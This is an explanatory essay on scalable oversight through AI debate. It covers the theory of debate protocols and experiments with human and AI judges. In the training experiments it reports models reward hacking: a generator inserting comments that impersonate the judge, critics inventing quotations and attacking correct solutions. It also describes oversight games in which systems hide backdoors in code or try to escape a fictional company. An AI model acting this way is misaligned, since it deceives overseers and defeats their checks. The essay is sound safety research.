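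Christiano and colleagues argued that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences, can work one after another, and can waste a lot of effort as long as the result improves. Even without these advantages, human organisations often outperform individuals. This is a good reply to worries about incentives but a weaker one to worries about misunderstanding, because if the person at the top leaves something important out of the question, even perfectly cooperative copies will leave it out too.

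Errors can also arise in how the parts fit together, even when each part is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider how people might use AI-written research to decide whether the next AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Some parts of that decision remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

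Combining the parts may be harder still, because their uncertainties are related. Suppose ten studies all find no scheming, and each had a 30 percent chance of missing it if it was there. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be about one in 170,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and every study would miss the scheming if it were. Then the chance of all ten missing it is at least 10 percent, even though each study's own chance of missing it is still 30 percent. A judge who assessed every study perfectly would still be far too confident after combining them as if they were independent.

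Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing oversight scheme handles such connections satisfactorily. Relying on a few key studies would make the connections easier to trace, but if an AI system chose the studies, people would have to trust its choice.

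## What does debate demand of its judge in theory?

When people split a judgment into parts, someone has to check every part. Debate is supposed to let the judge check only one, because a second model looks for a flawed part and wins if it finds one.

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, the judge picks the debater who told the most useful truth. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a wrong one.

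A debater with a wrong answer is at a disadvantage because its case must contain a false claim or a step that doesn't follow, and it has to defend whichever step its opponent attacks. The honest debater has to attack only one step, and the judge rules only on that step.

### A debate traced to its last step

One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers a range contains. There are six up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. Alice must split any disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

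Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob disputes the second count. Alice now says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. Alice puts one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the last count, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge needs to know only that 15 is 3 times 5 and that Alice's counts added up at each split. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if her counts add up, at least one half of any overcounted range must also be overcounted. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 splits, and the judge still tests only one number.

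On everyday questions, a judge might change sides after every statement, so the verdict means little unless the debate continues until one side has no answer left. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

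The judge also has to follow an unfamiliar rule. A debater who makes one moving point and one misleading point should lose if the opponent exposes the misleading one. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will be tempted to keep believing the moving one.

### What perfect debaters could achieve

A fast judge working alone can settle only problems that are easy to solve. If a single model supplies answers, the judge can settle problems whose answers are easy to check, which is the class NP. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with which a perfectly played debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In the earlier toy inequality, debate reduces *v* to the ability needed to judge the last step, however large *g* is.

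Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to a step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge looks only there. If the calculation has *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits the judge reads to identify the step Bob means, and the other three bits are the step's two inputs and its output. The judge reads 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. It can't read far fewer, because judging an answer that depends on all *n* bits of a question requires reading at least log₂(*n*) bits.

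Both results assume perfect play, meaning the debaters find any flaw, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach that class. They also assume debaters of about equal strength, since a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways its opponent can't refute.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which people acted as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found rules against several tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant halfway through, one rule let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can locate with reasonable effort.

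They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one to attack. Reliably choosing a false one each time the range is split again would amount to factoring the number.

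If the honest debater has to guess at each split with even odds, the chance of guessing right at all 20 splits is about one in a million. The debate then ends on a claim such as "this particular number does not divide RSA-2048", which is almost certainly true and which the judge can check with a single division. The wrong side therefore wins the debate even though the judge rules correctly on the last step.

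The judge can't simply distrust arguments like this, because a dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument contains an error that is too hard to find. In the RSA example, the judge might still see that one argument is much more suspicious than the other, but in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could construct misleading arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

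A debate therefore needs both an easy last step and an honest debater who can find the flaw in an argument, not just recognize that its conclusion is wrong. Critique assistance requires the same of its critic. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They expect the problem to affect amplification too.

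### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring one model to write out a complete argument at the start, in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The other model then points to a mistake. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, so people could give feedback on a very long contract by judging a small, fixed number of its sentences.

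The protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out a study because of a supposed flaw. It must also predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say 75 percent. If the other model objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

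These predictions can each be slightly wrong, and the errors could add up in a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a limit, *K*, on how sensitive the result is to such errors. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must shift by less than *K* points. The number of judgments grows with *K*², so the protocol saves no judgments when *K* is close to the number of steps.

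The theorem shows only that the number of judgments stops growing, and that number can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a practical protocol might need far fewer answers.

This kind of debate demands more of the debaters, who must be able to write arguments that the judge can check step by step. An expert may be justifiably confident of a conclusion because of long experience, but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check this way. An AI system may know things in the same way, and this kind of debate can't verify them.

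### Putting odds on each claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to short debates that explore only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, splits a question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error. In the last round, a human judges the subclaim.

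Suppose Alice falsely says that a number is prime. Alice divides the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. One claim is false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a range blindly and says that Bob's estimate is too low, the range is empty nine times in ten, and the estimate was 10 points too low. One time in ten, it was 90 points too high. Alice's average gain is

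0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find. Bob only has to give odds that Alice cannot beat, which he can do without locating the flaw. The paper proves that this takes Bob computation comparable to Alice's, as long as each claim is split into only a few subclaims.

However, Bob can also give low odds to true claims. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that survives some doubt about each of its parts. The paper calls a split *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong,

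chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

This must hold however the errors are correlated. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs every one of 100 subclaims has *ρ* = 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each could be enough to defeat it. (The version of July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, after an error in an earlier one had invalidated the main theorem.)

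A strategy supported by several separate considerations might have a stable argument. The protocol would reject a strategy that depends on one delicate chain of forecasts, even if it was right, because its argument would be unstable. Irving's team accepts this because the protocol needs stability only to be useful. Even without stable arguments, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average.

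The protocol may also prevent silent failure. If the prover can't find stable arguments that it knows to be correct, its average reward falls below a known threshold, and developers can see that training has failed. But with *d* levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) when the last round is worth at most 1. For *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, so it could take very many debates to tell success from failure.

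### Doing without the second debater

All these forms of debate rely on one of the two models arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic in some settings and remove the opponent.

Cryptographers have ways for a weak computer to verify a powerful one's calculations. But these methods require a precise mathematical description of every operation, and nobody can describe human judgment that way. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method with a single prover can work for every task that uses such judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the overseer has to check them all.

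Chen and colleagues require the task to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the judgments change. The model reports the judgments that people would supposedly make and proves that its conclusion follows from them. The overseer then asks people to make a random sample of these judgments themselves. If the conclusion is wrong, more than a fraction *ε* of the reported judgments must be wrong, so a modest sample will probably include one of the wrong ones.

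With *ε* = 5 percent, 59 random checks have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a wrong judgment, whether the task has a thousand judgments or a billion. The conference schedule from the discussion of splitting would not qualify, because a single clash ruins it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. They also have a protocol that needs only one check when the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern, but it suits databases better than human opinions.

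*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by using the developer's control over the model. The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next. The model can't coordinate its answers because it doesn't remember the other questions. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

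In a test of this, a program that recognises handwritten digits replaced the human judge. Checking a result took a median of about 76 judgments, while computing the largest result directly took 67 million. The chance of accepting a wrong result was at most one in a trillion. Such a small sample can give that guarantee only if about 30 percent of the judgments must be wrong before the result changes, and a contract or a mathematical proof can fail with far fewer errors.

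A third protocol came out of research on confidentiality. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that it is impossible in general for an overseer to check a conclusion without learning anything about the private data behind it, even with debate and even if the overseer is slow. For example, a company can't have a laboratory test a secret molecule without revealing to the laboratory what the molecule is.

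It becomes possible if the laboratory, or whoever else makes the judgments, signs each one digitally. The model can then prove that it holds signed judgments supporting its conclusion without revealing them. This method needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust task, but the overseer has to trust the signer. It saves work only for the overseer, because the signer still has to make every judgment that the task uses.

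Someone must also describe the task precisely. The overseer doesn't have to be able to carry it out, but in the rewinding protocol, for example, the overseer has to read a complete description of the computation once before checking any results. For the caffeine review, the description could be a list of instructions for finding, excluding and combining studies. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, the model can propose the plan, and the instructions are then to check every step of the plan's justification and carry it out. Nobody has such a list of instructions for judging a ten-year strategy.

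| Protocol | Judge's task | Judgments needed | What replaces a large gap for the whole task | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Rule on the last disputed claim | One verdict; as few as log₂(*s*) + 3 bits to read | Perfect play by both debaters | Flaws that neither debater can find |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check one step of a written argument | A fixed number, which grows with *K*² | A complete argument that people could check | Knowledge that no such argument can express |
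| Prover–estimator debate | Settle one claim at the end | One per debate | A stable argument that the prover can fully answer for | Delicate arguments, which it rejects even if they are right |
| Single prover, robust task | Repeat a random sample of judgments | About 1/*ε*, more in some versions | A result that survives some wrong judgments | A result that depends on a few judgments |
| Single prover with rewinding | Repeat a random sample of judgments | About 1/*ε* | A robust task and a complete reset of the model | Memory outside the saved state |
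| Signed judgments | Make and sign every judgment | All that the task uses | Trust in the signer, and secure cryptography | A dishonest signer or a stolen key |

### When judges make the same mistakes

These guarantees assume that the judge's answers are correct, or that their errors average out over many answers, but errors don't average out when judges share a misconception. A debater can expose a flaw, but this helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise to verify work. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*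 lists good human input as a separate requirement, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and assurance that training explores enough of the possible behaviour.

Debate can make a small bias much worse. Suppose judges are wrong about 1 percent of the questions people normally ask. If debaters learn which ones, they can steer every debate towards them, and the judges could then be wrong nearly every time.

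Another post from the institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a limited fraction *ε* of questions. The other debater can then win only with an argument that survives any errors within that limit. The robust single-prover protocols offer similar protection. If a result holds with up to 10 percent of judgments wrong, and people get 4 percent wrong, the model would have to misreport more than 6 percent to change it. Catching at least one misreport with 95 percent probability would then take 49 random checks, compared with 29 if people were always right.

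It is hard to decide which questions the fraction should refer to. If it covers all the questions people normally ask, every question that matters to one debate could fall within the permitted 1 percent. The attacker could then overrule the judge on all of them, and even a correct argument would lose. If the fraction covers only the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, someone has to show that judges are usually right about those questions, which may be unlike any that people normally ask.

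A commenter asked how to measure the error rate without ground truth. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, which works only if extra effort makes the answers more accurate. The other was to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the developers can guard against while the system still makes useful progress, but not how often the judges are wrong.

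## Does debate help weaker judges in experiments?

Debate's guarantees assume ideal conditions, but real debaters miss flaws and real judges make mistakes. Researchers have therefore tested whether debate helps without those conditions, nearly always using questions whose answers they already know.

In early experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for rival answers to hard questions about short stories, but neither one-round nor two-round debates made the judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine.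 Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as people did. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60 percent when a person did.

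In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between AIs helped judges answer questions about stories they could not see, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when no text is hidden from the judge. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate nine kinds of question in front of four AI judges. On questions about a hidden article, three of the four judges did better with debate than on their own. On questions without one, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not clearly gain. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with debate than on their own.

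Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but Kenton and colleagues concede that a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. When the consultant instead argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, but they also rejected right ones slightly more often.

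In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. The model debated copies of itself, and training favoured speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side, whether or not that side was right. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant the same way made it more persuasive but did not make judges more accurate.

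Rebuttals seem to have added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77 percent of the time after debates, and 75 percent after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Having an opponent made more difference to what the models learned. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before, while the consultant mostly repeated its own quotations.

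### A missing text is not a missing skill

In most of the experiments where debate helped, the judge lacked access to a text rather than the ability to answer the question. For example, Arnesen and colleagues asked whether a family in a science fiction story is travelling to found a colony or to make money. The judge could have answered by reading the story. A debater who quotes the right line gives the judge the missing information, and the judge can trust the quote because software has checked it.

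If a judge can read every line of a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is valid, quoting a line doesn't help. A debater has to find the faulty step and explain the fault in terms that the judge can check. In the notation of the earlier toy inequality, a judge who cannot see a text still has ability *h* above the level *v* that the task requires, and lacks only the evidence. When the judge is weaker at reasoning, *h* is below *v*, and the debate has to lower *v*.

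In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it read the article itself, which is direct evidence that the judges lacked only access to the article. Hiding the article also leaves more room for improvement, because a judge without it can do little better than guess between the two answers.

Experiments with hidden texts are still relevant to oversight, because an overseer who has no time to read a contract of several thousand pages is in much the same position as the judges in these experiments. The experiments are weaker evidence about an overseer who reads the whole contract but does not understand it.

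### Training against a critic

Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind went on to train a model through debates without a hidden text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the result. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and each debate had three steps:

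1. The generator solves the problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.

The generator's reward is the share of votes it receives, *r*, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. A single model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout and could solve 67 percent of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

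The researchers compared three training methods: debate, training on the judge's votes without a critic, and training on the true answers. In the first two, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly what a perfect judge would achieve, so the gap that debate could close is the difference between the first and last rows. Debate recovered

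(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 percent

of it.

The two-point difference at the peak matters less than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, so the reward did not reveal the failure. The researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one, and accuracy with a critic stayed close to its peak. Developers without the true answers would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful to them than one that reaches a similar peak and then declines.

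Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of its answers contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert such comments, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

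The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers ran debate four times, training without a critic three times, and training on the true answers only once. They also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into solving problems.

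The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge was fooled earlier in training. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. The reply only partly made up for the weakening, because the weakened judge's verdicts were still less reliable. Adding a reply did not help the normal judge.

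With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. The generator's replies were just as shrill. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw a reply, though the researchers do not fully understand why.

Two simpler remedies failed. In the first, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, as in ordinary preference feedback. The generator learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would help the judge spot a wrong one. In the second, the generator had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions, possibly because the format left the generator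 less capacity for the mathematics.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked in these experiments only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit can also weaken valid critiques.

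In most of the runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. But the critic received more reward whenever the generator lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Its critiques often identified steps that the generator had skipped. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, but these objections seldom won a majority of the votes.

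A separate team got a less reassuring result with a similar set-up and easier problems. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions with harsh, baseless critiques, and the judge rejected more and more of those solutions. In a two-round version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

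The generator could still improve because, as with preference feedback, correct solutions only had to receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. A judge who rejects 90 percent of wrong solutions and 80 percent of correct ones meets that condition. Debates with such a judge can therefore help train a generator, but using the verdicts to check individual solutions would discard most of the correct ones.

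*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different result to the other team's easier problems. That team's model could already solve most of them, so the team had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. The limit on the critic's words may also matter, but nobody has tested the two explanations side by side.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 by selecting among existing answers instead of training a model. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The group then calculated how accurate the generator would be if it submitted whichever of up to 20 solutions a weaker judge scored highest.

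On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy, and also reduced the problem on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference. Letting the generator reply helped on programs and grid puzzles but hurt on proofs, where the generator would have done better with more time to think.

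In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because selecting the best of 20 solutions can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often, while long training can discover new ones that a fixed critic cannot answer. Arcadia Alignment also tested too few questions to detect a small benefit from a better critic, and its judges had to give a verdict without reasoning.

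### People and weaker models as judges

None of the training experiments used human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from humans and more than 75,000 from AI models. They trained neither the debaters nor the judges. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions covered ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up.

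The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate, and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general subject, for example, that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let the researchers count how often a debate corrected a mistake and how often it created one. In the table, the AI judges have no assigned beliefs.

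| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before → after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | Yes |
| People (89) | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% → 58.4% | No |
| People (80) | Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% → 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | No |
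| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% → 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% → 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% → 47.5% | Yes |

After judging a debate, 21 percent of people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and only 4 percent switched the other way. In consultancy, where people received one-sided advice, switches in the two directions were almost balanced, so accuracy barely changed. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

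The human result is encouraging but modest. An accuracy of 57.6 percent over 92 judgments is too close to 50 percent to rule out guessing. The people who saw a debate started about 10 points lower than those who saw a consultant, so they had more mistakes to correct. They finished 9 points higher, but a simple calculation suggests that groups of this size would differ by that much about one time in four by chance.

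Some of the other gains are also uncertain. Judges who started out less confident seemed to benefit more, but the difference was not significant. A separate group of people improved from 52 to 63 percent after a debate, but this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and discussing the question with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further. But when the researchers combined individual answers into groups of three and counted the votes, accuracy rose significantly, from 43 to 62.5 percent.

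*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had already tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to hold firmer views. Human judges' accuracy improved less on these claims, though it was also higher to begin with.

Among AI judges, debate significantly helped one of the five larger models and none of the small ones, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell to chance. Carro and colleagues think the larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could offer them little new information. All five larger models were still far more accurate than the human judges after the debates. The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold mistaken or correct beliefs, so that they would start nearer 50 percent accuracy. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three. That test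 is hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons.

### What kind of judge does debate need?

To benefit from debate, a judge must be able to follow the arguments and still have something to learn from them. In the 2024 experiments without a hidden text, debate harmed both the weakest judge and the judge that was as capable as the debaters. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their AI judges, though they did not systematically vary the gap in ability. Their human judges gained from debate even though they probably knew much less than the debaters, so a large capability gap does not rule out a benefit. Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions, that the critic classifies answers better than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. These conditions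 fit the results better than any fixed difference in general ability does.

Training a better critic helps only if the judge responds to its arguments. The Google DeepMind researchers used the true answers to train one critic to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could learn to recognise correct solutions but struggled to convince this judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic or because it rarely changed its verdict.

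Human judges also have weaknesses. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who reached the wrong verdict had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 percent of cases and had stopped after a single round in 25 percent. Requiring another round would prevent the second mistake. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well, which better debaters might correct.

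What the judge is asked to decide also matters. In the mathematics experiments, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a critic can expose a faulty step without showing that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem, which raises *v* back towards *g*, the ability needed to do the task. A debate in which the judge ruled on the disputed step would be closer to the theory and might suit a weaker judge.

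### From mathematics to open-ended work

Mathematics problems and quiz questions have one right answer, which limits what a critic can achieve by quibbling. A ten-year strategy always has weaknesses, so a critic whose job is to attack it can always find objections that are at least partly true. The judge then has to decide how much each objection matters, and a persuasive debater has far more room to influence that decision than to make a wrong mathematical answer look right. In the quiz experiments, the judge also chose between a true statement and a false one, whereas two strategies may both be reasonable or both be bad.

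In a summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team says it hopes debate will provide accurate supervision for "fuzzy" tasks of this kind, but one of its own results suggests that this will be difficult. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, accuracy on new problems suffered more when the reward came from the true answers than from the judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them, since the same trick can work on many problems while mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore pick up habits from even a few tasks with an exploitable judge and use them on other tasks.

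Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks because it reasoned that if debate training fails there, it will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. Success on mathematics is much weaker evidence that debate training will work on vaguer tasks. The Google DeepMind researchers could see from the rewards alone that an unrestricted critic won nearly every debate, but they needed the true answers to confirm that a word limit kept the judge accurate. Developers who set such a limit for debates about strategy or alignment research would have no answers to check it against.

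## How fast does oversight weaken as the overseen system pulls ahead?

Most debate experiments, including those with trained debaters, tested only a few pairings of judge and debater, so they provide little evidence of how quickly a judge falls behind as debaters improve. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this by having up to 14 language models play four oversight games against each other. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or stop an overseen system that is trying to get past it.

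Every model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time. One that is 200 points behind wins 24 percent of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

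These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected that as general ability increases, skill at a game would be flat at first, then rise, then flatten again. For example, a toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer one. At the other end, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so more intelligence doesn't help either. The researchers found all three phases in a simple counting game they used as a test.

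| Game | What happens | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and the overseer decides which is right | Overseers improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers, the overseers, try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The system hides a flaw in a program, and the overseer inspects the program | Both improve, systems faster | 10.0% |
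| Wargames | In a role-play, the system tries to escape from a fictional company and the overseer tries to prevent it | Overseers improve, systems hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the other three games, but a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games.

The 400-point gap is also wider than any the researchers tested. Their widest was 274 points, between their weakest model, with a general rating of 1103, and their strongest, an early-2025 version of GPT-4o rated 1377. They got the success rates at 400 points by extending the fitted lines and assuming that skill never levels off. This matters most in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest systems won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger systems did better there because more of their hidden flaws worked, though the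 flaws that worked were no harder to detect. That improvement has to stop once nearly every attempt works, so the extended line may exaggerate how quickly oversight fails.

### Why the gap alone doesn't settle the result

Suppose the overseer has general rating *x* and the system is *D* points above it. While both players' skill is still rising, each rating in the game follows a straight line, with slope *m*_G for overseers and *m*_H for systems. Then

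E_H − E_G = *m*_H *D* − *A* − (*m*_G − *m*_H)*x*,

where *A* is the overseer's starting advantage, meaning its lead in the game over an equally able system when *x* is zero.

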